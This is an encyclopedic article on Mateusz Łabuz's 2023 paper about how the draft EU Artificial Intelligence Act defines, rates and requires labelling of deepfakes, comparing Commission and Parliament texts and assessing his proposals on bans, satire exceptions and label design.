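# Mateusz Łabuz's 2023 paper "Regulating Deep Fakes in the Artificial Intelligence Act"

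## The draft law that the paper examined, 2021 to 2023

*Regulating Deep Fakes in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Mateusz Łabuz, is an article on the European Union's plans to regulate deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that have been made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) and falsely appear genuine. *Applied Cybersecurity & Internet Governance*, a journal of the Polish research institute NASK, received the manuscript on 14 September 2023 and published it on 27 October. The EU was then still negotiating the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), its general law on AI, and the rules on deepfakes were a small part of the draft. Łabuz compared the deepfake rules in the European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 with those in the amendments that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023.

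Łabuz thought the rules were a useful first step, and Parliament's version better than the Commission's, but he called the protection they offered "basic at best". The main rule was a duty to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. People who make deepfakes to deceive or humiliate have no reason to comply, so he expected the rules to miss most malicious deepfakes, especially sexual deepfakes of real people who have not consented, which he called "deep porn". He cited estimates that pornographic material may account for more than 90% of all deepfakes online.

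Łabuz was a Polish diplomat at the time. The paper lists his affiliations as the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany, where he earned a doctorate with research on deepfakes and other synthetic media. Poland, like every member state, had a seat in the Council of the EU, one of the institutions negotiating the Act, but he presented his proposals as his own, using phrases such as "in the author's opinion". He had earlier been responsible for security policy at the embassy in Berlin, according to his author page, *Mateusz Łabuz*, on the Polish technology site Spider's Web.

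In November 2024 Łabuz left the foreign service and joined the IFSH, a peace research institute at the University of Hamburg. He heads its International Cybersecurity project. The institute's staff page, *Dr Mateusz Łabuz*, lists synthetic media and their regulation first among his research subjects. The 2023 paper is the earliest item on deepfakes in his IFSH publication list, and the only older entries are two volumes on humanitarian law that he helped to edit in 2019. Since that paper, he has written three more journal articles on the AI Act's treatment of deepfakes, studies of their use in election campaigns, policy papers on sexual deepfakes, and a 2026 book on synthetic media, *Przed waszą erą*, which also came out in German.

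### Deepfakes and their uses

The word "deepfake" combines "fake" with "deep learning", the branch of AI behind the technique. Łabuz and the drafters of the AI Act write it as two words, "deep fake". Łabuz dates the first deepfakes to 2017 and cites a 2021 legal study by van der Sloot, Wagensveld and Koops for the view that the technology's history began with pornography. Deepfake systems use neural networks, which detect patterns in existing data and use them to generate new content (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). By 2023 the results were often hard to tell from real recordings. Łabuz cites a 2022 study in which Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid found that viewers could not distinguish synthetic faces from real ones and rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy.

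Łabuz writes that people shown in deepfakes may suffer defamation, ridicule, sexual humiliation and lasting psychological damage. Deepfakes can also spread disinformation, distort elections, carry hate speech, erode trust in the news media, and threaten economic stability and equality between women and men. He warns that this list is incomplete.

Łabuz's examples come mostly from 2022 and 2023. Russia used a fake video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to call on his troops to surrender. In a German deepfake, the economy minister, Robert Habeck, seemed to announce that all the country's outdoor swimming pools would close because of violent incidents. Someone generated a reading from *Mein Kampf* in the voice of the actress Emma Watson.

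Deepfakes also cast doubt on genuine recordings, because once people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone caught on a real tape can dismiss it as fake. Scholars call this advantage the "liar's dividend". Łabuz notes that one side in a British custody battle had already used manipulated material as evidence, and that some defendants elsewhere had claimed the evidence against them was fake.

Łabuz argued that every legal solution should allow for the legitimate uses of deepfakes in the media, education, leisure and healthcare, and he did not want lawmakers to treat the technology as harmful in itself. He cited two neuroscience researchers, Becker and Laycock, who wrote that the bad reputation of the word "deepfake" might make people hesitate over legitimate research. Deepfakes are awkward to regulate because the same software can produce a teaching aid or a forged confession, depending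 on how a person uses it.

Before the AI Act, few laws dealt with deepfakes by name. Victims had to rely on general civil, criminal or copyright law, which already made many malicious deepfakes illegal. Łabuz saw enforcement as the weak point, but he still thought the wording of the AI Act mattered because he expected it to become a reference for later EU laws, national parliaments and perhaps countries outside Europe.

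### How the AI Act sorts systems by risk

The European Commission modelled much of the draft AI Act on EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a machine or a toy is safe before selling it. It did not design the Act around deepfakes or harmful content in general. In the *Explanatory Memorandum* that introduces the draft, officials gave two main reasons for a common law. AI could endanger people's health, safety and fundamental rights in ways that existing law did not fully cover, and some member states were considering their own rules, which could have split the European market.

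The Commission proposed stricter obligations for more dangerous uses of AI. The memorandum divides uses into those with unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk. It adds separate transparency obligations, which are duties to disclose that content is AI-made or that a person is dealing with an AI system. Most of the examples below come from the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

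| Part of the draft | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring by governments; harmful manipulation through subliminal techniques | A ban |
| High risk | Exam scoring; robot-assisted surgery; police tools for judging the reliability of evidence | Access to the market only after the provider has met strict requirements |
| Low or minimal risk | Spam filters; AI-enabled video games | No new duties; voluntary codes of conduct |
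| Separate transparency rules | Chatbots; emotion recognition; deepfakes | A duty to inform the people exposed |

Most of the draft's obligations applied to high-risk systems. They fell mainly on the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system and places it on the market. Before selling software that grades exams, for example, a provider would have to control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and records, give customers clear information, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the software was accurate, robust and secure. The provider would then assess its own compliance, although an outside body would do this for a few kinds of system, such as remote biometric identification. Finally, the provider would enter the product in a public EU database, monitor it once it was in use, and report serious incidents to the national authorities.

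The draft classed two groups of systems as high-risk. The first was safety components in products that already needed an outside safety check. The second was systems for particular uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as education, policing and border control. The Commission could later add uses to that list, but only within fields the law had already named.

The provider's intended purpose for the system decided each case. That test works well enough for exam software, which has one obvious use. It fits deepfakes poorly, because the maker of a general video tool can truthfully state a harmless purpose while some customers use the tool for blackmail.

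In its draft, the Commission put deepfakes under Title IV, on transparency, with chatbots and systems that detect emotions or sort people by biometric data. It did not include them among the banned or high-risk uses. In the memorandum, the Commission justified this separate part by the "specific risks of manipulation" that such systems pose, and said it expected disclosure to let people make an informed choice or step back from a situation. It also announced exceptions for purposes such as law enforcement and freedom of expression.

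This placement meant that a tool for making deepfakes needed no assessment before sale and no entry in the EU database unless some other feature made it high-risk. The "user" had to disclose deepfakes. In the drafts, that word meant a person or body using an AI system in a professional capacity, not the audience. The adopted Act calls them a "deployer".

Commentators soon called these systems "limited risk". The name has no basis in the memorandum's list of three categories, but the Commission encouraged it. Its web page announcing the draft, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), listed four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Łabuz described the place of deepfakes in the scheme as a "quasi-category". The caution is justified, because the transparency rules did not really form a level between high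 and minimal risk. In a recital, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, the Commission wrote that systems of this kind could pose risks of deception "irrespective of whether they qualify as high-risk or not". A system could therefore be subject to both the duty to disclose and the high-risk requirements. Łabuz went on to examine whether some deepfakes also belonged in the high-risk category.

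### From the Commission draft to the negotiations of 2023

In the EU, the Commission proposes laws. The Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend and adopt them. The two had an equal say over the AI Act. Their choice mattered more because the Act was a regulation. Unlike a directive, which each country turns into national law in its own way, it would apply directly across the EU after adoption, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* pointed out when the draft appeared.

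The Commission set out its plans in a white paper in February 2020, and that October Parliament asked it for legislation on the ethics of AI. The Commission published the draft on 21 April 2021. Parliament and the Council then worked out their positions separately.

The Council adopted its version, known as a "general approach", on 6 December 2022, before the Parliament adopted its own. The Council's press release, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), describes a narrower definition of AI, a ban on social scoring that extended to private companies, and an extra filter to keep systems without significant risks out of the high-risk category. It does not mention deepfakes, but one change was relevant to them. The ministers stated that people using AI for non-professional purposes would fall outside the Act, "except for the transparency obligations". Under that wording, a private person who made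 a deepfake might have had to label it, whereas the Commission had left personal, non-professional activity out of its definition of a user.

Parliament took longer to settle its position. Several of its committees proposed their own wording on deepfakes during 2022, and they disagreed about what the term should cover and how dangerous such material was. The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, adding a legal definition of deepfakes to the Act and rewriting the labelling duty and its exceptions in much greater detail. The two institutions could then begin "trilogues", closed negotiations in which their representatives and the Commission's look for a text that both institutions can accept.

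### The paper's aim and its limits

Łabuz wrote in August 2023, during these negotiations. No agreed text existed, so he could examine only the institutions' starting positions. He compared two, the Commission draft and the Parliament amendments, which he names in a footnote. He left out the Council's general approach, although it had been public for eight months. This is a gap because the final wording would have to satisfy the Council as much as Parliament, and because the Council's position on private users is important for deepfakes, many of which come from amateurs.

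Łabuz wanted to assess the draft Act's provisions on deepfakes and point out their shortcomings while they could still be fixed. He also hoped to guide national lawmakers, who he thought would have to deal with deepfakes sooner or later whatever the EU decided. He read the provisions closely, compared the Commission's wording with Parliament's and both with other EU laws and proposals that describe similar material, and tested the provisions against published research and recent cases. He gathered no data of his own, so his judgements about how the rules would work are forecasts based on earlier experience with disinformation and on what other experts had written about the draft.

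Łabuz wrote that the study "might become obsolete" once the EU adopted the Act, and he called this a significant limitation. He argued that criticism of a draft can still inform the debate during negotiations. The negotiators had little time left to consider his criticism, because Parliament and the Council reached a compromise in December 2023, less than two months after the paper appeared.

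## The paper on what counts as a deepfake and how risky it is

Łabuz began with the definition, because it would decide which material the labelling duty covered and because he expected later laws to copy it. The Commission draft described deepfakes only in the labelling duty itself, Article 52(3), where the term appeared in brackets after the description. It did not include the term among the definitions in Article 3. Łabuz called this a "quasi-definition". Parliament added a proper definition to Article 3(1), as point 44d. It also rewrote the description in Article 52(3), so its version described deepfakes twice, in different words.

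Łabuz divided Parliament's definition, point 44d, into four aspects. The technical aspect is the method used to make the content, and the typological aspect is the medium. The subjective aspect is who or what the content depicts, and the effectual aspect is the false impression it gives. Content must fit the definition in all four aspects to count as a deepfake. The scheme also works for the two versions of Article 52(3).

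| Aspect | Commission draft, Article 52(3) | Parliament amendments, Article 3(1), point 44d | Parliament amendments, Article 52(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Output of an AI system | "produced using AI techniques, including machine learning and deep learning" | Output of an AI system |
| Typological | Image, audio or video | Audio, image or video | "text, audio or visual content" |
| Subjective | Content that "appreciably resembles" existing "persons, objects, places or other entities or events" | Persons "appearing to say or do things they did not say or do" | People appearing to do so "without their consent" |
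| Effectual | "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful" | "would falsely appear to be authentic or truthful" | Same as point 44d |

Łabuz welcomed the decision to define deep fakes at all. He also praised Parliament for naming machine learning and deep learning, and for deleting the words "to a person" from the Commission's description. He thought the deletion widened the range of "entities that can be targeted". He gave no example, but a cloned voice that fools a bank's automated identity check might be one.

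Under the technical criterion, an authority might have to prove that someone used AI. Łabuz thought this could be difficult or impossible even with the best tools. Angelica Fernandez had already raised the problem in *Deep fakes*, a 2021 article on the Commission draft. She cited a detection contest launched in 2019 that drew 2,114 participants. The best program correctly classified only 65% of previously unseen videos.

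The criterion also excludes cruder fakes. Fernandez describes a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, slowed down to make her seem drunk. Facebook could not apply its ban on deepfakes because the video involved no AI. Łabuz remarks that Parliament's definition did not seem to offer a reasonable alternative to the technical criterion. Twitter's policy offered one by covering media significantly and deceptively altered by any means, but a law about AI systems could hardly have adopted that test.

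### Persons, text and other EU laws

Łabuz objected mainly that Parliament had limited the definition to depictions of people. In May 2023, an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media and caused short-term losses on the New York Stock Exchange. Bloomberg called it "possibly the first instance of an AI-generated image moving the market". The image did not show anyone saying or doing anything, so it fell outside Parliament's definition.

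Łabuz lists other pictures without people that could cause unrest or spread disinformation, such as images of natural disasters, military equipment, war damage or the desecration of religious symbols. He also mentions forged satellite images, which some states have allegedly already used.

He therefore asked the negotiators to restore the Commission's longer list. In June 2022, Parliament's industry committee had proposed another model, a definition based on events that never happened, with no mention of persons. Łabuz's argument is convincing, because people who see a fake disaster photograph need a warning as much as people who see a fake speech. The adopted Act returned to a longer list, although Łabuz (2025), in *A Teleological Interpretation of the Definition of DeepFakes*, examined the problems that the word "existing" in that list might cause.

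Parliament also left it unclear whether text can be a deepfake. Its definition names only audio, images and video, but its labelling rule, Article 52(3), adds text to the list and then gives the term "deep fake" in brackets. Read literally, the rule widens the definition. The EU's cybersecurity agency, Europol and NATO limit the term to audio and visual content, while some researchers also apply it to text.

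Parliament's culture committee proposed including "text or scripts" in June 2022. Mesarčík, Soľárová and colleagues (2021) had already made the same request in *Stance on the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament*. Łabuz rightly complained that they gave no proper reason for it. They cite technical work on machine-written fake news but do not explain why such text belongs under the same rule as video. Łabuz agreed that AI-written text should carry a disclosure, but he preferred a separate provision for it. He is less definite in his conclusions, where he only asks the negotiators to "reconsider" the possible omission of text.

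He found further mismatches outside these two articles:

- **Recital 70 of the draft AI Act**, which Parliament left unchanged, describes realistic fakes of "persons, places or events". It does not use the word "deepfake" or mention objects.
- **Recital 19 of the proposed directive on violence against women**, from March 2022, deals with sexual deepfakes. It nevertheless includes "objects, places or other entities or events" in its description. Łabuz found this surprising, since the person depicted is what matters in such material.
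- **Article 35(1)(k) of the Digital Services Act (DSA)**, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, lists the prominent marking of realistic fakes among the measures that very large platforms may have to take. It covers persons, objects, places and events, again without the word "deepfake".

Łabuz argued that once the AI Act defined the term, every other EU description had to cover the same things. He focused on what the fakes depict and did not address the fact that neither the DSA passage nor the directive's recital mentions AI. A platform might therefore have to mark a hand-edited photograph that was not a deepfake under the AI Act. Identical wording would remove that mismatch but would not always be an improvement, because a woman whose face someone has pasted into a pornographic picture suffers much the same harm whether or not that person used AI.

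### Four test cases

Four examples show how much depended on the wording. Each is assumed to seem genuine and not to fall under an exception, such as the one for satire.

| Example | Commission draft, Article 52(3) | Parliament amendments, point 44d | Parliament amendments, Article 52(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon image | Deepfake | Not a deepfake: no person | Not a deepfake: no person |
| A politician's cloned voice, used without her consent for a speech she never gave | Deepfake | Deepfake | Deepfake |
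| An AI-written news story with an invented quotation from a minister | Not a deepfake: text | Not a deepfake: text | Deepfake, on a literal reading |
| An actor's digital double in an advertisement she never filmed but agreed to | Deepfake | Deepfake | Not a deepfake: she consented |

Only the cloned voice counts as a deepfake under all three texts. Parliament's amendments would have required a deepfake label on the news story, which doesn't meet their definition of a deepfake, but not on the actor's double, which does. Even adding text would have had a limited effect, because a false story that didn't attribute invented words or actions to anyone would still not have needed a label.

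The actor's double falls outside the definition because of the phrase "without their consent", which Łabuz quotes but does not analyse. He asked the negotiators to reconcile Article 52(3) with the definition, but he singled out the medium and the things depicted, not consent.

This is a significant omission, because a deepfake can deceive viewers even if the person shown consented to it. A party leader could commission a fake video of himself rescuing flood victims. Because he had agreed to it, Parliament's wording would not have required anyone to label it as a deepfake, even if it fooled many voters. A consent test fits poorly in a duty whose main purpose is to warn viewers, though it would suit a law that protects people's control over their own image.

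### Whether deepfakes imply an intent to deceive

None of the three texts makes the creator's intention a condition. Fernandez compared scholars' and technology companies' definitions and found that they broadly agreed on two elements, the use of AI and the potential to deceive. She added that regulators should consider intent. Drawing on the philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter, she wrote that deepfakes are "not inherently deceptive" and that their deceptive effect comes from the creator's intent and the conditions in which they are released.

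Łabuz quoted her point about intent, left out the conditions of release, and called her approach "only partially correct". He argued that a deepfake by its nature presents a false or distorted reality "and thus implies intent to deceive recipients".

A deepfake does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. A history teacher who animates a portrait of Napoleon and tells the class how she did it presents something false without trying to mislead anyone. Łabuz himself accepted such uses. He wrote that the technology should be considered "neutral" and that a deepfake's purpose determines its character. If every deepfake implied an intent to deceive, purpose could not separate the harmless ones from the harmful ones in this way.

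His claim also conflicts with his view of the labelling duty. He expected people who set out to deceive to ignore the duty, so it can work only if some people make deepfakes without meaning to deceive. He may have meant only that creators of deepfakes try to make them look real, which is more plausible but does not contradict Fernandez.

Łabuz's account works better for such cases, because the same clip can deceive one audience and inform another, depending on how it is released. But Łabuz is not entirely consistent, since the abstract lists the creator's intent as one of the two defining elements instead of the potential to deceive. Łabuz also says the Commission included intent in its description, although the draft refers only to how the content would appear.

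Fernandez suggested reserving the word "deepfake" for deceitful material, calling legitimate creations "synthetic media", and requiring labels only for the deceitful kind. The teacher would then not have to add a pointless label. But someone would have to judge the intention behind each clip, which Fernandez acknowledged takes a human reviewer who can consider the context. The drafts' test was simpler because an official can assess whether a video looks genuine without knowing why someone made it.

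### The case for a high-risk rating

A test based on appearance does not separate harmless deepfakes from dangerous ones. Łabuz noted that his four aspects leave out context, which often determines how harmful a deepfake is. This made it difficult to decide whether the Commission was right to leave deepfakes out of the high-risk category and impose only a transparency obligation.

Mesarčík and colleagues, at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Bratislava, thought the Commission was wrong not to rate deepfakes as high-risk. It had given other systems that rating because they might damage people's prospects in education or work, or their rights in court. They argued that deepfakes could also violate fundamental rights, citing the harassment of women and fakes of political leaders. They accused the Commission of giving no rationale for the lower rating and of failing to define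 the inappropriate use of deepfakes. But they granted that deepfakes "might not be inherently harmful", which weakens the case for putting all of them in the high-risk category.

Fernandez found some support for a higher rating in an earlier draft of the Act that had leaked to the press. Its criteria for high-risk systems included harm to democratic processes and to fundamental rights, and she thought tools for making deepfakes could have met them. The Commission replaced those criteria before it published the proposal, and she thought such tools could not meet the new ones.

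Łabuz thought the published draft still gave some grounds for a higher rating. The Commission's explanatory memorandum describes high-risk systems as posing a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and he had no doubt that some deepfakes fit that description. He added that some might use subliminal techniques, which the draft banned. He was thinking of personalised videos that exploit facial resemblance and mimicry to win a viewer's trust, though he admitted it would be hard to say when a deepfake became subliminal.

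Two of Parliament's committees also had doubts about the Commission's rating. Their draft report of April 2022 proposed a new Recital 40a, under which some systems would be both high-risk and subject to transparency obligations. It gave deepfakes of existing people as an example, because they can manipulate viewers and harm the people they depict. The full Parliament did not move deepfakes into the high-risk category in June 2023. Łabuz wanted the Act to include an explanation like the one in Recital 40a whatever the final rating, to make the public more aware of the danger.

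He also cited the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's state governments, and wrote that it had suggested considering deepfakes as high-risk, which overstates its position. In its resolution of 17 September, the Bundesrat (2021) did criticise the low rating, because people can use deepfakes to manipulate public debate covertly. It wanted further rules for particular sectors, but did not expressly ask for the high-risk category. It also said the Commission had rightly left the media-law side to the member states, which have the power to legislate on it. The European Commission's formal reply, *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zu dem Beschluss des Bundesrates* (2021), merely acknowledges the chamber's views on the media sector and does not mention the rating of deepfakes.

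### The case against it

Łabuz cited the variety of deepfakes as a reason not to rate them all as high-risk. He quoted the legal scholar R. T. Toparlak, who wrote that "some deep fakes are going to be high-risk, while others are completely harmless". Łabuz also worried that excessive regulation would make the EU less competitive.

Łabuz thought it unrealistic to assign each deepfake a risk category based on its purpose and context, though he wrote that in theory these should decide it. People produce far more audio and video than any institution could check, and checking it would probably require human reviewers. He also doubted that a higher risk rating would achieve much, since people who make malicious deepfakes would ignore the stricter duties too.

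Łabuz only briefly discusses another difficulty, that the Act rates systems by their intended purpose. A provider could test a video generator for accuracy and security, as the high-risk rules require, and a customer could still use it to humiliate a former partner.

### Police tools for detecting deepfakes

The Commission put only one kind of deepfake-related software in the high-risk category, the tools that police and other law enforcement authorities use to detect deepfakes. Software for making deepfakes carried only the duty to disclose. Łabuz thought it made no sense to regulate tools that protect against deepfakes more strictly than the software that makes them.

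Researchers at the European Parliamentary Research Service had defended the difference by arguing that "It is surveillance by the state individuals need protection from". Łabuz found this unconvincing because deepfakes have malicious uses that the state needs to counter. The Bundesrat had a more practical objection, fearing that the assessments and other duties attached to high-risk systems would delay investigations.

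Fernandez asked the Commission to explain the difference, but she did not assume that the same rules should apply to both kinds of software. The two kinds can rely on different technologies, and the law regulates how people use them. She also worried that heavy obligations could discourage fact-checkers and human rights groups, which need detection tools but may lack the money to comply.

Parliament removed the detection tools from the high-risk list and from the recital that mentioned them, a change Łabuz praised as "common-sense". But he noticed that the list still included police systems for evaluating the reliability of evidence. A detector that checks whether a video in a criminal case is genuine could fall under that entry, so he asked the negotiators to clarify it.

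The Commission's original choice was more defensible than Łabuz allowed. If a detector wrongly declares a genuine alibi video fake, an innocent person may go to prison. The best program in the contest that Fernandez cites misjudged about a third of unseen videos, so it makes sense to require accuracy tests and human oversight before the police rely on such software. Łabuz himself wrote that any risk assessment should consider how effective and credible the tools are. The Commission may have rated the risk of software that makes deepfakes too low, but that did not justify relaxing the rules for detectors.

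### His proposed exceptions and ban

Łabuz proposed a compromise in which deepfakes in general would keep their light risk rating and transparency obligations. Lawmakers would then define narrow groups of deepfakes by the precise harm they cause, and either move those groups into the high-risk category or ban them. As an example of stricter treatment, he suggested extra protection for candidates before an election. He wanted a complete ban on creating and disseminating non-consensual sexual deepfakes, since a label would not prevent the harm to the person shown.

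The idea of protecting candidates is hard to fit into the Act. Few companies would market a tool specifically for faking politicians, so a high-risk entry for that purpose would apply to almost nobody. An entry for every tool that could fake a politician would also cover ordinary video software and undo the compromise. Łabuz does not say which requirements should apply, who should meet them, or how long before an election the protection should begin.

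The proposed ban avoids much of this difficulty because sexual content and lack of consent are enough to identify the harm, whatever purpose the maker claims. Łabuz did not expect even an outright ban to be completely effective, because most people who make deepfakes want to deceive and will try to get round legal and technical safeguards. According to Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), both Parliament and the Council had proposed by April 2026 to add the creation of non-consensual sexual deepfakes to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices.

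## The paper on labels, satire and enforcement

Łabuz wanted most deepfakes to remain subject to transparency obligations alone, so his approach depended heavily on how well those obligations would work. The Commission draft set out the duty on deepfakes in a single sentence, which required users to "disclose that the content has been artificially generated or manipulated". The Commission did not specify how, when or to whom, so a note on the maker's own website might have been enough.

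Parliament filled most of these gaps, as the side-by-side text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows.

| Point | Commission draft | Parliament amendments |
|---|---|---|
| What users must disclose | That the content is AI-made or altered | The same, plus the maker's name "whenever possible" |
| Form | Not specified | A label that the recipient can clearly see, in line with technical standards |
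| Timing | Not specified | At the latest when a person first encounters the content |
| Vulnerable people | No provision | Information accessible to children and people with disabilities, with ways to flag content where appropriate |

Łabuz regarded the new wording with "cautious optimism". He considered the phrase "appropriate, timely, clear and visible" very important, but thought nobody could judge the labels until standards bodies worked out the details. He did not discuss the duty to name the maker. That duty would help viewers who want to know which party or company is behind a clip, but it could also expose an anonymous critic of a government.

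### What a label cannot do

Łabuz called it "obviously irrational" to expect hostile states or other malicious groups to label their deepfakes, and gave Russia's fake Zelensky video as an example. He concluded that authorities could not have enforced the labelling duty in most of the cases he examined, even if EU law had applied to them.

A label also does little for the person shown. In May 2023, Muharrem İnce withdrew from Turkey's presidential election after a sex video appeared, and he accused Russia of meddling. Łabuz treats the video as an established deepfake, but the *Guardian*, which he cites, called it an "alleged sex tape" in its headline. If the video was a deepfake, a label might have corrected voters' beliefs, but it would not have stopped strangers from watching. Łabuz notes that female victims of non-consensual pornography report depression, anxiety and trauma.

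Łabuz took much of this argument from earlier critics of the Commission draft. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius had written in 2021 that disclosure "may only partially assist the subject". In 2022, experts at the Hertie School, a university in Berlin, published a critique titled *The false promise of transparent deep fakes*. They expected the obligations to apply to "only a small portion" of deepfakes. Łabuz adopted the estimate and the phrase "false promise" in his conclusions.

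Later research supports him on the lasting damage. Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues studied how voters react over time to deepfakes of politicians, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. The videos reduced support for the politicians they targeted, and fact-checks did not fully undo the harm. But the team did not test AI labels. Viewers usually read a fact-check after watching the video, whereas Parliament wanted the label to appear no later than first exposure, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage an early label would prevent.

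Łabuz still thought partial protection was worth having, even if the Act eliminated only a small number of deepfakes. He expected the Act to reduce the number of deepfakes in circulation, especially those made by people with unsophisticated software. He thought it also needed support from other measures, such as watermarks, ways to authenticate genuine recordings, and education.

Łabuz's expectation about unsophisticated software is doubtful, because many of the people who use it are amateurs, whom the Commission draft exempted. Parliament left it unclear whether they were still exempt, because it changed "user" to "deployer" in other parts of the Act but kept "users" in the deepfake clause. The duty more clearly applied to advertising agencies, broadcasters and political parties. A label on a party's campaign video would be useful, but it would not reduce the number of amateur fakes, which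 were Łabuz's concern.

### Users or the companies that make the tools

Both drafts required the provider of a chatbot to ensure that people knew they were dealing with a machine, but for deepfakes they placed the duty on the user. Łabuz doubted this was justified. He cited the media scholars Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos, who argued in 2023 that responsibility should lie primarily with providers. They feared that the Act would otherwise shift the burden to end users and disregard the risk of people misusing certain systems.

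Łabuz proposed additional obligations for providers, though he did not say exactly what they should be. He thought they would make it harder for people without special skills to produce unmarked deepfakes. A video generator could, for example, add a mark to every clip. Someone who wanted to pass a clip off as real would then have to remove the mark or find another tool. Specialists could do this, and Łabuz accepted that such obligations would not eliminate harmful deepfakes.

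The proposal is sound as an addition to the user's duty, but could not replace that duty. A provider knows that its software made a clip, but usually doesn't know whether the user will present it as a cartoon, an advertisement or a news report. The user does know, and can write a notice that suits the audience. The adopted Act gave duties to both providers and users.

### How a label should look

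Łabuz made a separate proposal for each medium:

- **Video:** a text notice that stays on screen throughout playback.
- **Images:** a clear text notice that forms part of the image itself.
- **Audio:** a spoken notice at least at the beginning and the end, adjusted to the length of the recording.

He pointed to a 2023 Washington State bill on election communications as a possible model. Under the bill, anyone sued over a manipulated campaign message could use a proper disclosure as a defence. The disclosure had to state that the image, video or audio "has been manipulated". On a video, it had to stay visible throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text on screen. In audio longer than two minutes, a speaker had to repeat it at least every two minutes.

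Łabuz wanted the same label on partly altered content. He feared that labeling only certain passages would give makers another way to mislead people, such as disclosing a harmless edit while hiding the important one. But if a one-hour documentary contains ten seconds of a cloned voice, a general label also casts doubt on the genuine footage, and a politician caught on camera in that footage could exploit the doubt. Listing the altered passages on the general label would solve much of this problem.

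Łabuz supported the case for labels with a German survey in which 84% of respondents wanted deepfakes to carry one. Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, surveyed 1,002 people aged 16 and over by telephone, according to *Deepfakes in Germany*, a summary by the Bavarian research institute bidt. Only 15% could explain the term "deepfake" well, and another 23% had basic knowledge. Bitkom's *Täuschend echt, aber alles Lüge* (2023) reported that a third had never heard of deepfakes and 81% thought they could not recognise one.

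He concluded that labels should use simple, concrete language. That is sensible, since a label with the word "deepfake" would mean little to many Germans. In another Bitkom survey, of 1,004 people, 34% did not know the word. The 84% figure shows only that people want labels and is not evidence that labels work.

For evidence of that kind, Łabuz turned to a Dutch experiment. Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues, in *The effect of traffic light veracity labels on perceptions of political advertising*, tested labels on 1,054 people in October 2019. Everyone watched the same 46-second advertisement for a higher minimum wage. One group saw it without a label, and each of the other seven groups saw a different label:

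- A red, orange or green traffic light appeared for ten seconds before the video, with a text that the message contained false, partly false or no false information.
- The same three lights appeared in the corner of the screen during the first ten seconds of the video.
- A plain text before the video stated that nobody had yet checked whether the information was true.

Only two of the seven labels, the red and orange lights shown during the video, significantly changed how credible people found the message. The red light lowered its credibility by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, and the orange light by 0.69. The labels shown before the video had no significant effect, even though more people noticed them. Dobber and colleagues suggest that viewers may have found these labels too directive or mistaken them for advertisements.

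Łabuz reported the study too favourably. He wrote that "even such basic disclosure" significantly increases scepticism, without mentioning that most of the labels had no such effect. He also linked the study to deepfakes, although the video was a genuine trade union advertisement and the labels were about truth, not AI. A notice that a video is false gives viewers a much stronger reason to doubt it than a notice that someone made it with AI. The results fit his preference for a notice during playback, but Parliament's wording would also have allowed a notice before the video, which had no significant effect in the experiment.

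The experiment also showed a danger of labelling, because the red and orange labels made people trust the advertisement less even though it contained no false information. Elsewhere in the paper, Łabuz cites *Deepfake Warnings for Political Videos Increase Disbelief but Do Not Improve Discernment*, by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, but he does not apply its finding to the labelling duty. The finding is relevant to that duty because warnings that make people doubt true and false videos alike would help anyone who wants to dismiss a genuine recording.

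Łabuz called label design "understudied" and asked for more experiments. Three years later, *Combating deepfakes* (Zheng, Gui and Ou, 2026) pointed out that there was still little research on how particular features of a label affect viewers. In a press release that the German science news service idw published about another study of AI labels, a researcher named Höltervennhoff warned that "Transparency alone is not sufficient" and that it matters how users understand the labels. The release recommends combining labels with education and other ways of checking content, much as Łabuz did.

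### Satire and the "just joking" defence

The Commission draft did not require users to label a deepfake if its use was "necessary for the exercise of the right to freedom of expression" or the freedom of the arts and sciences, with safeguards for other people's rights. Parliament kept this exception and added a lighter duty for "evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional" works. Their makers still had to disclose the deepfake, but in a way that did not "hamper the display of the work".

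Łabuz feared that people would abuse these rules. He borrowed the phrase "just joking" from Henry Ajder and Joshua Glick's 2021 report on deepfakes and satire, which describes how people can spread harmful material under the guise of humour. In the United States, supporters of Donald Trump and Ron DeSantis were already publishing deepfakes that ridiculed the rival candidate. If anyone objects to such a clip, its maker can call it a joke, even if viewers believed it was real.

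Łabuz was also concerned about the word "evidently". Whether a joke is evident depends on the audience's knowledge of politics and the media, and he thought lawmakers had overestimated how well people can recognise one. A joke may also be clear on a comedy programme but not in a 20-second clip posted elsewhere.

Łabuz found a smaller flaw in the lighter duty, which required an "appropriate clear and visible" disclosure but omitted the word "timely". Without that word, a film-maker might have argued that a notice in the closing credits was enough.

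Łabuz proposed the same labelling rule for all deepfakes. He argued that viewers need a label when satire isn't obvious, and that makers of obvious satire should not mind one. He wanted people to see labels as "a standard rather than an arduous obligation". A practical advantage of the proposal is that a notice inside the picture is more likely to survive when someone reposts the clip without its context.

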